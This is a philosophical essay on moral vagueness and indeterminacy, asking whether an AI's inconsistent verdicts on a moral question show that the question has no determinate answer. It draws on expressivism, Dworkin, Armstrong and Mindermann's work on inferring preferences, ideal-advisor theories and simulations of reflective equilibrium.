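Expressivists hold that a moral judgement is an attitude, such as disapproval, and not a belief that represents the world. They have to say what attitude someone has when judging that an act is neither clearly permissible nor clearly wrong. Dougherty's survey raises several possibilities: the person might be unsure whether the act is wrong, have conflicting attitudes, or have a further attitude special to borderline cases. Baima (2014) argues that vagueness is a problem for expressivism and an advantage for its rival cognitivism, on which moral judgements are beliefs.

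Gamester gives an expressivist explanation of moral vagueness in terms of resistance to inquiry. Roughly, someone who treats the amputation for 700 lives as borderline thinks further inquiry will not settle whether to permit it. This would distinguish vagueness from ordinary uncertainty, which gives you a reason to keep investigating.

An obvious difficulty is that inquiry can also fail to settle questions that have definite answers. Nobody will ever find out how many hairs Julius Caesar had on the day he died, but there was a definite number. An expressivist could reply that we are missing a fact about Caesar's head, while in the amputation case we may know every relevant fact about the arm and the lives and still be unable to decide. The account then depends on separating the moral question from the factual ones.

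Suppose someone judges the amputation permissible on Monday and wrong on Tuesday. On an expressivist view, the change need not mean they misdescribed a moral fact on either day. Holding both attitudes at once would be incoherent, and it would be unreasonable to treat either as the result of a successful inquiry. Some expressivists also use "true" in a thin sense, on which calling a judgement true is just agreeing with it. They can call one of the answers false, but in doing so they take a side on whether the amputation is permissible.

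Unlike that person, an AI that computes extrapolated volition reports other people's attitudes. What people would approve of after reflection is a question about their psychology, even if morality itself is a matter of attitudes. If they would end up with mixed attitudes to the policy, a plain yes and a plain no would both misdescribe them, and this would be a mistake even if expressivism about moral judgement is true.

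### Incommensurability and the small-improvement test

In a sorites series, a single quantity such as the number of lives increases step by step. Other comparisons are hard because they involve different kinds of value, as in Chang's example of choosing between careers in investment banking and interior design. Philosophers often call two options incommensurable when neither seems better and they do not seem equal.

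The small-improvement test can show that two options are not equal. Suppose you judge that neither banking nor design is the better career. The salary in banking then rises slightly, which makes banking better than it was. If the two careers had been equal, banking would now be better than design. So if you still judge that neither is better, and your judgements are right, the careers were not equal before the rise.

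Invented scores show how this could happen. Suppose banking scores 80 for money and 40 for creativity, while design scores 40 for money and 80 for creativity. If both values count equally, each career averages 60. A small improvement that raises banking's money score to 82 lifts its average to 61 and breaks the tie.

Suppose instead that reflection shows only that money should count for between 45% and 55% of the total. The original scores and the effects of a small and a large improvement to banking are then as follows.

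| Money score for banking | Banking and design if money counts for 45% | Banking and design if money counts for 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 58 and 62 | 62 and 58 |
| 82 | 58.9 and 62 | 63.1 and 58 |
| 90 | 62.5 and 62 | 67.5 and 58 |

The small improvement does not settle the comparison, because design still wins if money counts for 45% and banking still wins if it counts for 55%. With the large improvement, banking wins across the whole range.

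The test does not rule out ignorance. One career may be much better even though you cannot tell which, and a small rise in salary would not help you find out. The test is also hard to apply to an AI by counting how often its answer flips. An AI might change its weight for money between 45% and 55% in response to irrelevant wording. Its answer would keep flipping after the small improvement and stop after the large one, even if the correct weight were exactly 50%. The engineers would need some other reason to think the range of weights was legitimate.

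Philosophers also disagree about what incommensurability is. Chang holds that the careers are on a par. Dougherty notes that John Broome denies that parity exists and thinks these cases show only that "better" is vague. On Broome's view, each weight between 45% and 55% could count as one admissible way of making "better" precise.

In *Vague Value*, Dougherty gives two reasons for distinguishing vagueness from parity, if parity exists. First, a developing embryo can be a borderline case even when there are no two values to compare. Second, parity would itself have borderline cases. He imagines comparing Mozart with a series of ever less creative versions of Michelangelo. The first may be on a par with Mozart in creativity and the last is clearly less creative, but no particular version seems to mark the change.

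Broome, in *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?* (1997), argues that parity and vagueness cannot be combined in this way. Suppose it is definitely false that Michelangelo is more creative than Mozart, but not definitely false that Mozart is more creative than Michelangelo. Mozart then has an advantage, and if you had to award a prize for creativity, you should give it to him. Broome concludes that Mozart is more creative, so the comparison was not vague. A defender of parity can accept that Mozart should get the prize but deny that this makes him more creative, since a reason that settles a forced choice may not establish a ranking.

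The dispute affects how many mistakes an AI makes when it changes its answer. Suppose it says in one run that banking is the better career and in another that design is. On Broome's view neither answer is determinately false, while on Chang's both are false because the careers are on a par. But if the AI was only recommending a career, it may have made no mistake even on Chang's view, since either choice could be reasonable. The engineers therefore need to know whether they asked which option was better or which one to choose.

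### Acting when the answer is indeterminate

People may have to act even if a moral question has no determinate answer. Wen asks whether we should then perform the act, refrain from it, do whichever we prefer, or do nothing. In the amputation case, doing nothing is the same as refraining, and 700 people die.

A strict rule would allow an act only if it is determinately permissible, which protects the person whose arm is at stake. A lenient rule would allow any act that is not determinately wrong, which allows the 700 to be saved. The indeterminacy of the case gives no obvious reason to prefer either rule, so choosing between them needs a further moral argument.

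J. Robert G. Williams, in *Decision-Making under Indeterminacy* (2014), proposes that people should settle the indeterminacy arbitrarily when they have to choose, and then let that choice constrain their later ones. The two careers illustrate why the constraint matters. Suppose you have the version of the banking job with a money score of 82. You exchange it for the design job, which is reasonable if money counts for 45%. You then exchange that for the original banking job, with a money score of 80, which is reasonable if money counts for 55%. Each exchange looks acceptable on its own, but together they leave you with a worse version of the job you started with. If you had kept to a single weight, you would have refused at least one of them.

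An AI that settled an indeterminate question afresh each time could do similar damage. It might introduce the policy on Monday and cancel it on Tuesday, causing disruption both times, even if neither verdict was mistaken. The engineers would then have a practical reason to make its answers consistent. They should record that the consistency came from an arbitrary choice, so that nobody later mistakes it for evidence that the question has a determinate answer.

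Another approach is to maximize expected moral value. This means multiplying the moral value of each possible outcome of an act by its probability, adding up the results and choosing the act with the highest total. In *Ethical Vagueness and Practical Reasoning* (2017), Billy Dunaway argues that the right choice under this method depends on which theory of vagueness is true.

The choice of theory could affect what a person should do. Suppose that refusing to amputate has a value of 0, and that amputating has a value of +40 if it is permissible and −100 if it is wrong. An epistemicist who thinks there is a 60% chance that amputating is permissible gets an expected value of −16 (0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 100) and should refuse. Someone who believes there is no hidden boundary between permissible and wrong cannot treat the 60% as the chance that amputating falls on the permissible side. If they count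 only determinate moral facts, neither +40 nor −100 applies, and the calculation gives no reason to prefer either act.

The theory of vagueness alone does not settle the matter. A supervaluationist might treat the 60% as the share of admissible meanings on which the amputation is permissible. The expected value would again be −16, but the supervaluationist would need to explain why all admissible meanings should count equally.

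Silk argues in *Theories of Vagueness and Theories of Law* that the choice between theories of vagueness matters less in law than people often think. A court may have to rule on a borderline case whichever theory is correct, and an AI with a deadline could be in the same position. But if the AI used Dunaway's method, its programmers would have to decide what its probabilities were probabilities of, and epistemicists and supervaluationists would disagree about that.

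## Whether instability is evidence that there is no answer

When an AI answers the same moral question both ways, this does not show that the question has no determinate answer. Even if it had none, a method that worked perfectly would not have to waver. It could return "no determinate answer" every time, if that response were allowed.

### The invariance argument

Suppose an AI may answer a moral question "yes", "no" or "indeterminate". If the question is indeterminate, the correct answer is "indeterminate", and morally irrelevant changes to the wording or order don't alter that. An AI that switches between "yes" and "no" after such changes has therefore made a mistake. It has also made a mistake if the question is determinate, because one of its answers is false.

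The mistake may be only in the reporting. The AI might correctly find that the considerations do not settle the question about the policy, and then answer "yes" because its training favours definite answers. The engineers would then need to fix only how it states its conclusions.

Cian Dorr's *Vagueness Without Ignorance* gives some support to the first step of the argument, that the correct answer is "indeterminate". Dorr asks whether a glass that is two-thirds full is "pretty full", and argues that even someone who knew all the relevant facts would not want to say yes or no. Epistemicists reject this step, but their view also implies that one of the AI's two verdicts is false.

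The argument does not apply to the forced choice in the 20-run example. The order of the arguments may simply have broken a tie there, so a flip under forced choice may not be a fault. A tie-break can also give the same answer every time. If the engineers told the AI to answer no whenever a question is open, it would answer no 20 times out of 20. A steady answer under forced choice therefore may not mean that the question has an answer.

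Shapiro (2006), in *Vagueness in Context*, gives a reason to doubt the first step. He holds that in some cases a competent speaker can answer either way without misusing the words or getting the facts wrong. If he is right, a yes in one run and a no in the next could both be proper. But this freedom seems to belong to people deciding how to apply a word. The engineers want the AI to report what humanity would permit, and if humanity could answer either way, the AI should report that.

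People do not behave like the ideal method. In *Vagueness, response dependence and rule following* (2005), Crispin Wright says that in borderline cases we find weak and conflicting opinions, which differ between competent judges and change over time within a single judge. He denies that these judges typically recognise such a case as one in which no verdict is due. An AI that learned to judge as people do might waver too, but this doesn't refute the invariance argument, which is about a correct method.

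*The Rumsfeld Effect* (Hampton, Aina and colleagues, 2012) suggests that a third option may not help much. In its experiment, 32 students judged 150 statements twice, a week apart. Half had to choose between "true" and "false", and the other half could also answer "not 100% sure either way". On general knowledge, the extra option raised consistency from 82% to 90%, after an adjustment for the number of options. On whether something belongs to a category such as fruit or sport, consistency was 82% without the option and 81% with it. The students apparently found it as hard to be consistent about what is clearly a fruit as about what is a fruit. The study was small, and "not 100% sure" covers ignorance as well as indeterminacy, so students might have used an option that meant "there is no answer" differently.

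### Borderline cases of "borderline"

The invariance argument assumes that every question either is or is not indeterminate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reason to doubt this: "borderline case" seems to have borderline cases of its own, which philosophers call higher-order vagueness. Suppose again that the admissible boundaries in the amputation series run from about 300 to about 1,000 lives. At 305 lives, it may be unclear whether the amputation is a borderline case or is determinately wrong. An AI that answers "no" under one wording and "indeterminate" under another may then have made no clear mistake.

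The engineers could add a fourth answer, "unclear whether it is indeterminate", but it would also be unclear exactly which cases that answer covers. According to the encyclopedia, adding any finite number of categories still leaves a sharp line somewhere. So no finite list of answers guarantees that a correct method will be steady.

Fewer flips are excusable on this reply than it may seem. At 305 lives, a switch between "no" and "indeterminate" is excusable, but a "yes" is not, because it is clearly wrong there. A yes and a no would both be excusable only in a case near both edges of the borderline region, which could exist only if the region were very narrow. The engineers should therefore count switches between yes and no separately from switches that involve "indeterminate".

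Some philosophers, including Wright, also think higher-order vagueness is an illusion. They point out that speakers do not talk about borderline borderline cases. This is fairly weak evidence, because people rarely need such a phrase. But if these philosophers are right, the reply fails altogether.

### Dworkin on "no right answer"

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to treating a question as indeterminate just because nobody can settle it. In *Objectivity and Truth* (1996), he imagines being bewildered about whether abortion is wicked. In some moods one set of arguments seems better to him, and in other moods the opposite set does. He thinks this entitles him to say only that he is uncertain.

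Being uncertain about a moral question is different from calling it indeterminate. Someone who is uncertain whether abortion is wicked can consistently hold that it either is or is not, while someone who calls the question indeterminate denies this. Dworkin treats that denial as a third position on abortion, which needs as much support as the other two. A person can be uncertain just because they have found no convincing reason on either side, but to call the question indeterminate they need a reason to think that no such reasons exist.

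The distinction between uncertainty and indeterminacy can affect what people do. Dworkin cites the Catholic Church's argument that even people who are uncertain whether a fetus is a person should oppose abortion, because abortion would be so terrible if the fetus were one. This argument doesn't apply to someone who is convinced that the question has no right answer, since on that view there is no truth to get wrong. Similarly, the engineers have a reason to be cautious about the policy if they are uncertain whether it is right, but they lose that reason if they conclude that there is no answer.

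Dworkin does accept some claims of indeterminacy. He thinks Picasso was a greater artist than Braque, but that Picasso and Beethoven cannot be ranked and were not exactly equal. He supports this with a theory of art on which an achievement is a response to a particular tradition, so artists from different traditions can be ranked only when the difference between them is very large. In the Greek tragedy *Antigone*, Antigone must decide whether to bury her brother against the king's orders. Anyone who says that neither choice was right has to reject utilitarianism, which implies that there was a right answer even if nobody can work it out. In his earlier essay *No Right Answer*, Dworkin rejected attempts to derive indeterminacy in law from vagueness or from controversy alone.

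On Dworkin's view, the eight no's in the varied batch entitle the engineers only to uncertainty, and this seems right. He also requires that any further support for concluding there is no answer be a moral view, which is less clearly right. Constantinescu repeats a sorites series from Roy Sorensen. It starts with drawing 5,000 millilitres of someone's blood for tests, which is definitely wrong, and goes down to drawing one. Such a series is a reason to expect borderline cases, and it does not depend on anyone changing their mind. Dworkin could reply that "no single millilitre makes the difference" is itself a moral claim, but if so, it is one that many people find convincing.

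Dworkin also gives an example in which Congress orders a statue of Picasso or Beethoven, whichever was the greater artist. The agency in charge can't rank them but has to act, so it may consider which statue the public would prefer or which would do more for appreciation of the arts. He concludes that delegating the question has changed it. An AI forced to say yes or no about a policy might likewise start to weigh the effects of each verdict, and different wordings of the question could draw its attention to different effects.

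### Indeterminacy as an explanation of disagreement

Some moral realists appeal to indeterminacy more readily than Dworkin does, because it helps them answer an objection. Critics of realism argue that moral disputes would not be so persistent if there were objective moral facts. In a passage that Constantinescu quotes, Russ Shafer-Landau replies that some questions have no uniquely correct answer, which would explain why even idealized people might fail to agree on them. Derek Parfit adds that people may argue about an act because they assume it must be either wrong or not wrong, and that they might stop if they gave up this assumption.

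Constantinescu calls this the vagueness defence. He also applies it to a single person, who may be ambivalent about a borderline case because they feel strong reasons on both sides. An AI that weighed the same considerations might change its answer for a similar reason.

The defence conflicts with Dworkin's argument less than it seems to. Shafer-Landau uses indeterminacy to explain disagreement, but he does not treat disagreement as proof of indeterminacy. He expects the realist to try to show that the disputed question is indeterminate. Unless the realist shows this, ignorance or self-interest could explain the dispute just as well.

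Constantinescu doubts that every realist can use the defence. He imagines Abe, a psychotherapist who has promised to spend Saturday with his family when a desperate patient calls. It is clearly permissible for Abe to spend one hour with the patient and clearly impermissible to spend eight, but two hours is borderline. Constantinescu is arguing against realists who hold that moral properties are independent of our minds, cannot be reduced to natural properties, and give people reasons to act. If permissibility is itself vague, he argues, these realists will have to give up its independence from our minds, its irreducibility, or the way it depends on natural facts. If it is sharp, there is an exact minute at which Abe ought to leave, but that minute seems no more able to give him a reason to act than the unknowable taxi fare in Dougherty's example. Constantinescu accepts that moral words are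 vague, so his argument challenges only this kind of realism.

### Why close calls flip too

Close calls could produce the same ambivalence as borderline cases even if every moral question had an answer. Hampton and colleagues explain inconsistent categorization with a threshold model. A person judges how similar an olive is to a typical fruit and calls it a fruit if the similarity passes a threshold. Both the judgment and the threshold vary slightly between occasions, so answers change most often when the similarity is close to the threshold.

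The *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* applies the idea to the word "tall". If the threshold for calling a man tall varies around 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm, a man of 181 cm counts as tall on 58% of occasions and a man of 190 cm on 98%.

A moral version might give each policy a true score, above zero if the policy is permissible and below zero if not. In each run, the AI adds a normally distributed error to the score and answers yes if the result is above zero. The table gives the true score's distance from zero in standard deviations of this error.

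| Distance from the line | Chance of a wrong verdict | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 43% |
| 1 | 16% | 27% |
| 2 | 2% | 4% |

Every question in this model has a determinate answer, yet the flips are concentrated in the hard cases. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found the same pattern when their models compared arguments of nearly equal merit. The pattern therefore doesn't show that the hard cases lack answers.

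The wording can also cause the error, with each version of the question shifting the score by its own fixed amount. We would then expect a split of 12 to 8 from a permissible policy whose true score is about a quarter of a standard deviation above the line.

Allowing a third answer, "indeterminate", adds a second line to the model. Suppose the AI gives this answer whenever its score falls within one standard deviation of zero. For a question with a true score of exactly zero, it will answer "indeterminate" in 68% of runs, yes in 16%, and no in 16%. Two runs will give opposite verdicts about 5% of the time, even though the question lies in the middle of the indeterminate range. Hampton and colleagues expected a middle option to leave category judgments as inconsistent as before, because it adds a line without reducing the error.

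### How much a flip should count

Instability can still be evidence of indeterminacy if indeterminate questions produce it more often than determinate ones do. How strong the evidence is depends on the difference between the two rates.

In a hypothetical case, the engineers have 1,000 moral questions and believe that 300 of them are indeterminate. Their method is unstable on 90% of the indeterminate questions, or 270. If it is also unstable on 30% of the 700 determinate questions, or 210, then 270 of the 480 unstable questions are indeterminate. An unstable answer therefore raises the probability that a question is indeterminate from 0.3 to 0.56. If the method is unstable on only 5% of the determinate questions, or 35, the probability rises to 0.89.

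A steady answer is also informative. With the 30% rate, the method gives steady answers to 490 determinate and 30 indeterminate questions, so the probability that a question with a steady answer is indeterminate falls to about 0.06.

The result also depends on the starting estimate. Someone who agreed with Dworkin that indeterminacy needs special support might initially give it a probability of 0.02. With the more reliable method, a flip would raise this only to about 0.27. An epistemicist who was certain that every question has an answer would start at zero and stay there, however often the AI changed its answer.

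The 90% figure is the hardest to justify. If the engineers had told the AI to answer no whenever a question was open, a sound method would almost never flip on indeterminate questions. A flip would then be evidence against indeterminacy, because it would be more likely to come from an error on a determinate question. The engineers could try to measure how often answers flip on clear borderline cases, such as the middle of the amputation series, but philosophers disagree about whether even those are indeterminate.

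### Finding the right control questions

The engineers can use control questions to estimate how often answers flip on determinate questions. Without control questions, they cannot tell whether a flip should raise the probability of indeterminacy to 0.56 or to 0.89.

The controls also have to be as hard as the question about the policy. Suppose the engineers use easy ones, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, and find that the method is unstable on 5% of them. They would then calculate a 0.89 probability that the policy is indeterminate. But if the method is unstable on half of all determinate questions as hard as the one about the policy, the probability is about 0.44.

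Hard control questions are difficult to find because the cases people agree about are mostly easy. The engineers could instead write questions with a stipulated rule. For example, they could tell the AI to approve a project only if it saves more lives than it takes, and then hide two nearly equal totals in a long description. They could make such a question as hard as they like and still know the answer, but it would test reading and arithmetic more than moral judgment. Factual questions have a similar weakness, because an error rate measured on one kind of question may not apply to another. In Hampton and colleagues' experiment, students became more consistent about facts when they could say they were unsure, but not about categories.

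### What behaviour cannot show

To use control questions, the engineers must already know which answers are mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that the engineers could not learn this from behaviour alone. The paper models a person as a reward function, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to work out both the reward function and the planner from it.

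Their first theorem is that any reward function fits any behaviour if it is paired with the right planner. The proof is that one possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces that behaviour. More observation doesn't help, since the theorem holds even if the observer can predict what the person would do in every situation.

Suppose Bob approves of the policy when the case for it comes last and rejects it when the case against it comes last. Four accounts of Bob fit this and everything else he will ever do. He may have a settled view of the policy and a bias towards the last argument, in which case one of his answers is a mistake. He may be perfectly rational and value agreeing with whoever spoke last, in which case neither answer is a mistake. He may want nothing and follow a fixed pattern. Or he may always choose what he likes least.

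Choosing the simplest account would favour the three strange ones, at least if we measure simplicity as Armstrong and Mindermann do, by the length of the shortest computer program. Each strange account needs only a description of Bob's behaviour and a few extra lines, while the sensible account has to specify his biases in detail. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and ask why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

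The arguments that the sensible account of Bob's behaviour is longer are only informal, and they may be wrong. His behaviour comes from his brain, so the shortest program that reproduces it might have to describe his actual desires and biases. Even then, one could reverse both his values and the way he acts on them while adding almost nothing to the program's length, so simplicity would still not distinguish what Bob wants from its opposite.

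In practice, people judge each other's mistakes all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share normative assumptions that observation alone does not supply. These are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. One such assumption is that the order of the arguments should make no difference. The engineers rely on it when they call a change of order morally irrelevant and therefore call the resulting flip an error. The assumption is very plausible for order, but a similar one about point of view would be more open to dispute.

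Asking people which of their own answers are mistakes does not avoid the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which question order changed how people assessed their own values. In another study, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for one side.

None of this proves that Bob's preferences are indeterminate. In Dworkin's terms, an observer who can't tell which account is true has reason only to be uncertain. The follow-up post *Preferences as an instinctive stance*, however, treats attributing preferences as a stance we take to work out what people want and satisfy it, rather than to predict them. If there were nothing more to having a preference than being assigned one in this way, two equally reasonable sets of assumptions might give Bob different preferences, and there might be no fact about which he really had.

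The inner workings of the person or the AI may provide more evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob and calling his bet with a strong hand. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. If she were a computer program, we could tell from her code whether she called because she expected to win or because she expected to lose. The engineers could also look inside their AI to see whether it had found the policy open and then broken a tie, or had let the last argument change its assessment. They would first have to establish what its internal variables stand for. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a variable with a name like "chance of winning" may not represent what its name suggests.

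## Whether idealized reflection has a single endpoint

Even if the engineers inspect every step of their AI's reasoning and find no mistake, its answer might still depend on the order of the arguments. This could happen if ideal reflection can properly reach more than one endpoint. Yudkowsky allowed for several endpoints when the definition of volition varies, but here the definition stays the same. Philosophers debated this possibility before his proposal because several theories of what is good for a person also appeal to what that person would want after ideal reflection.

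### What a fully informed person would want

Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, begins with desires that disappear when someone learns more. A thirsty man stops wanting the liquid in a glass once he learns that it is poison. Someone who wants to see a man hanged loses the desire on learning that the man is the defence lawyer, not the accused. In each case, the information seems to have improved the person's desires. On full-information accounts, which generalize from such cases, what is good for you is roughly what you would want if you were fully informed.

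The rough version has a flaw, which crazy88 and a co-author illustrate in the LessWrong post *ideal advisor theories and personal cev*. If you want to see a film, it is good for you to look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of you would already know and would not want to look it up. Many philosophers therefore ask what your informed self would advise your actual self to want. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, calls such views "Ideal Advisor" accounts. In Peter Railton's version, the advisor is fully and vividly informed and makes no errors in reasoning. If two such advisors disagreed about the same person, neither would have made a mistake.

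Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, finds one way for this to happen. Richard Brandt proposed that "good" should mean what a person would still desire after "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly brings to mind every fact that could affect a desire, relying on the science of the day, public evidence and logic, but no value judgments. Velleman objects that people can represent the same fact to themselves in different ways, which may move them differently.

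Suppose that 3 in 10,000 people who donate a kidney die from the operation. A possible donor could read this figure, or she could look at a photograph of 10,000 faces with three crossed out. The photograph might put her off even if the figure did not. Brandt requires information to be vivid, but this does not clearly favour either presentation, and if she sees both, her reaction may just depend on which she sees last. To call one of her reactions a distortion, Brandt would need a standard for the right reaction, but he wanted the process to be free of value judgments.

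Information about whole ways of life raises a further problem. Rosati considers the choice between a religious and a secular life, or between the arts and business. Either choice would change what you love and hate so much that you would become a different person, and she asks how anyone could compare the two. According to Norlin (1995), who reviewed her paper, a fully informed self has to grasp the possible lives imaginatively as well as intellectually. One person probably could not do this for all of them.

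Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. As crazy88 and the co-author explain, two of his objections rest on the claims that people can evaluate some lives only by living them, and that living one life can make a person unable to experience another without bias. Suppose an advisor must try 20 years as a monk and 20 years as a financial trader. Whichever life she tries first may make the other seem unbearable, so the life she recommends may depend on the order, even though she ends up with the same information. Loeb also argues that the order of experiences may shape the informed judge.

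To get around this, Sobel considers having the advisor forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. He objects that suddenly remembering a monk's life, as someone who has also been a trader, may be nothing like living it. The process might also drive the advisor insane. Requiring the advisor to be sane may not help, because perhaps nobody who was still enough like the original person could go through the process and stay sane. Murphy (1999) quotes a more general form of Sobel's worry, that the limitations we remove from the advisor helped to shape our capacity to value things at all.

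Age causes a similar problem, even without exotic experiences. An informed version of you at 20 may give different advice from an informed version of you at 60. It seems arbitrary to listen to only one of them, and combining their advice requires a rule for weighing one against the other.

### Replies to the order objection

crazy88 and the co-author answer several of these objections with a parliament, an idea they take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An AI would simulate many versions of a person, starting from different times in the person's life and developing along different paths. Some of them would then vote and trade with one another. No member has to live every life, so nobody needs amnesia, and the votes combine the conflicting advice.

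This gives a single output, but someone must still choose the voting rule and the members. If 55% of the members favour the monastery, it wins under a simple majority but not under a two-thirds rule. crazy88 and the co-author concede that if most of the person's possible lives would lead to insanity, most members chosen at random could be insane. They also accept that no member could compare their own life with all the others.

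In a comment on the post, Yudkowsky disputes the assumption that living a life gives you the correct judgment of it. A version of him addicted to heroin would think heroin was an excellent idea, but he doesn't want an AI to treat that as a reason to give him heroin. He suggests that the advisor should use his current values to judge possible future experiences, including having new desires satisfied. The advisor would then consider the enthusiasm of the monk and the trader as information, without letting either of them decide.

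This is probably the best reply to the order objection, since who does the judging no longer depends on the order in which someone might live the lives. But it still needs current values that favour one life over the other, and someone already torn between the monastery and the trading floor may not have them. The reply also makes it harder to learn from experience that one's current values were too narrow, as people sometimes do when they have children or move to another country. Yudkowsky says he has not solved the problem of building such an advisor.

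Rosati also doubts that the informed self's judgments have authority over us. She argues that the full-information account identifies a person with their current system of motivation, and so cannot properly address what kind of person to be. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are part of that system. If a man wants revenge but wishes he were more forgiving, his informed self could then consider both attitudes. But his informed self would still have to decide which should prevail, and two informed versions of him could decide differently.

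### Choosing how to idealize

A theory of idealized reflection also has to specify which changes to a person count as idealization. Brainwashing and blows to the head can change people's values, but neither counts as reflection. If there were an independent truth about what is good for a person, we could choose the procedure that tracked it best. But if the result of reflection is what makes something good for you, there is no independent truth to check the procedure against.

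Full information does not resolve conflicts between values. Suppose Bob values both loyalty and fairness, and has to decide whether to report his brother for tax fraud. He could know every fact about the fraud and his brother and still have to decide which value matters more. An idealized Bob would need some way to decide. If the programmers tell him to trust calm judgment over strong feeling, or simple principles over particular intuitions, they are making a value judgment of their own.

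They might therefore use Bob's own views about how to reflect. But he may be as torn about how to reflect as he is about his brother. Treating his present views about method as final would also prevent him from correcting them. If his favourite rule of consistency required him to stop caring about his brother, he might reasonably reject the rule for that reason.

Using the method that Bob would choose after ideal reflection is circular, because the programmers would first have to decide how he should reflect. A method also isn't justified just because the people it produces approve of it. A cult's training would pass that test, since those who complete it usually think it showed them the truth. The programmers could add more time and more checks, but wherever they stopped, twice as much reflection might have changed the result.

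These difficulties would matter much less if all reasonable procedures converged, and perhaps they do. Partial agreement among Bob's idealized selves would not settle the question about his brother, but it might be enough for many other purposes. Similarly, Arbital's AI could act on people's agreement about paperclips without settling questions about pizza toppings.

A more radical view is that Bob's idealized selves are advisors he does not have to obey. He has to choose which of them to listen to, and that choice partly creates the values he will then have. If this is right, an AI may be unable to compute the answer about his brother even with perfect information, because part of the answer depends on a choice Bob has not made. The AI could predict what he would choose after one sequence of conversations, but that would not show that he was already committed to that choice.

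### Reflective equilibrium

Philosophers have a popular account of how to reflect on conflicting views, called reflective equilibrium. Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025), in *Reflective equilibrium*, describe it as a process that starts with your initial views on a subject. You look for a theory, or a few principles, that would systematize them. Where the theory and the views conflict, you keep adjusting one or the other until they fit together. The idea goes back to Nelson Goodman, and John Rawls named it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, your views can include general convictions as well as judgments about particular cases.

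Critics of the method have long suspected that it has more than one endpoint. Some say that people with different starting views will keep most of their differences. Others say that the result depends on the path taken, because several adjustments may be equally acceptable at some step or because people make adjustments in different orders. The LessWrong comment *A couple of quick points about "reflective equilibrium"* adds that someone may never reach an equilibrium, because their conclusions may keep changing as they revisit old arguments.

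In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) turned the method into a formal model that a computer can run. The model contains a small stock of sentences and their negations, and a set of valid arguments connecting them. An agent has commitments, which are the sentences it accepts, and a theory, which is a set of sentences meant to account for them. The commitments may not include both a sentence and its negation. The theory must meet a stricter condition, consistency with all the arguments.

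Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, gives an example about killing one person to save five. The agent starts with three commitments:

- A judge must not frame an innocent person and have her executed to save five hostages.
- A bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five.
- A bystander must not push a man in front of the trolley to save the five.

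One possible theory is that you must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone. This theory implies the first and third commitments but contradicts the second.

The model scores each combination of commitments and theory on three measures. Account is how well the commitments match what the theory implies. Systematicity is higher for a theory with few principles and many consequences. Faithfulness is how close the current commitments are to the initial ones. The total score is a weighted sum, and with Freivogel's weights it is

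Z = 0.55 × account + 0.35 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness.

Each measure ranges from 0 to 1. Completely abandoning the initial commitments would therefore subtract at most 0.10, while raising account by 0.2 would add 0.11.

The agent first keeps its commitments fixed and adopts the theory that gives the highest score. It then keeps that theory fixed and adopts the commitments that give the highest score. It repeats these two steps until neither changes anything. If several options tie, it chooses one at random. In the trolley example, the agent adopts the principle against killing and gives up its view that the bystander may divert the trolley.

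An agent can stop at a point that is not the best available. Beisbart and colleagues therefore define a full equilibrium as an endpoint where the commitments are exactly what the theory implies and no other combination of commitments and theory has a higher total score. The result of the trolley example meets both conditions.

### What the simulations found

Freivogel used the model to test whether agents converge. He generated 13,000 random sets of arguments, each connecting seven sentences, and gave each set two random starting points. He followed every branch that a tie created and counted only the endpoints that were full equilibria.

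| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Starting points that led to at least one full equilibrium | 13,621 of 26,000 (52%) |
| Of these, starting points that led to exactly one | 10,440 of 13,621 (77%) |
| Pairs of starting points with one full equilibrium each that reached the same one | 648 of 2,444 (27%) |

The second row is the most relevant to the engineers' problem. In the remaining 23% of cases, an agent with the same starting commitments, arguments and weights could reach two or more different full equilibria. These equilibria had exactly the same score, and the computation contained no mistake. Which one the agent reached depended only on how it broke a tie.

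Different starting points made disagreement much more common, but reflection still brought agents closer together. Freivogel also checked whether two agents could combine their commitments without contradicting themselves or the arguments. At the start, 7% of pairs could do this, and at the end 31% could. He thinks the preference for systematic theories explains the improvement, because it leaves fewer theories to choose from. When he gave systematicity a low weight, fewer pairs of endpoints were compatible, and when he gave it a high weight, more were. How far agents converge therefore depends partly on how much weight the programmers give to simple, wide-ranging theories, and as with Bob, they cannot derive this weight from the facts.

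In a second experiment, Freivogel took 30 sets of arguments and started from every possible set of commitments. An agent can accept, reject or leave open each of seven sentences, which gives 2,186 starting points (3⁷ − 1, excluding the empty set). A median of 870 starting points per set of arguments led to a full equilibrium, and the median number of different equilibria was only 22. So reflection eliminated most of the possible outlooks. But in all 30 cases, every sentence was accepted in at least one equilibrium and rejected in at least one other, so the engineers would have nothing left if they kept only what all the equilibria had in common.

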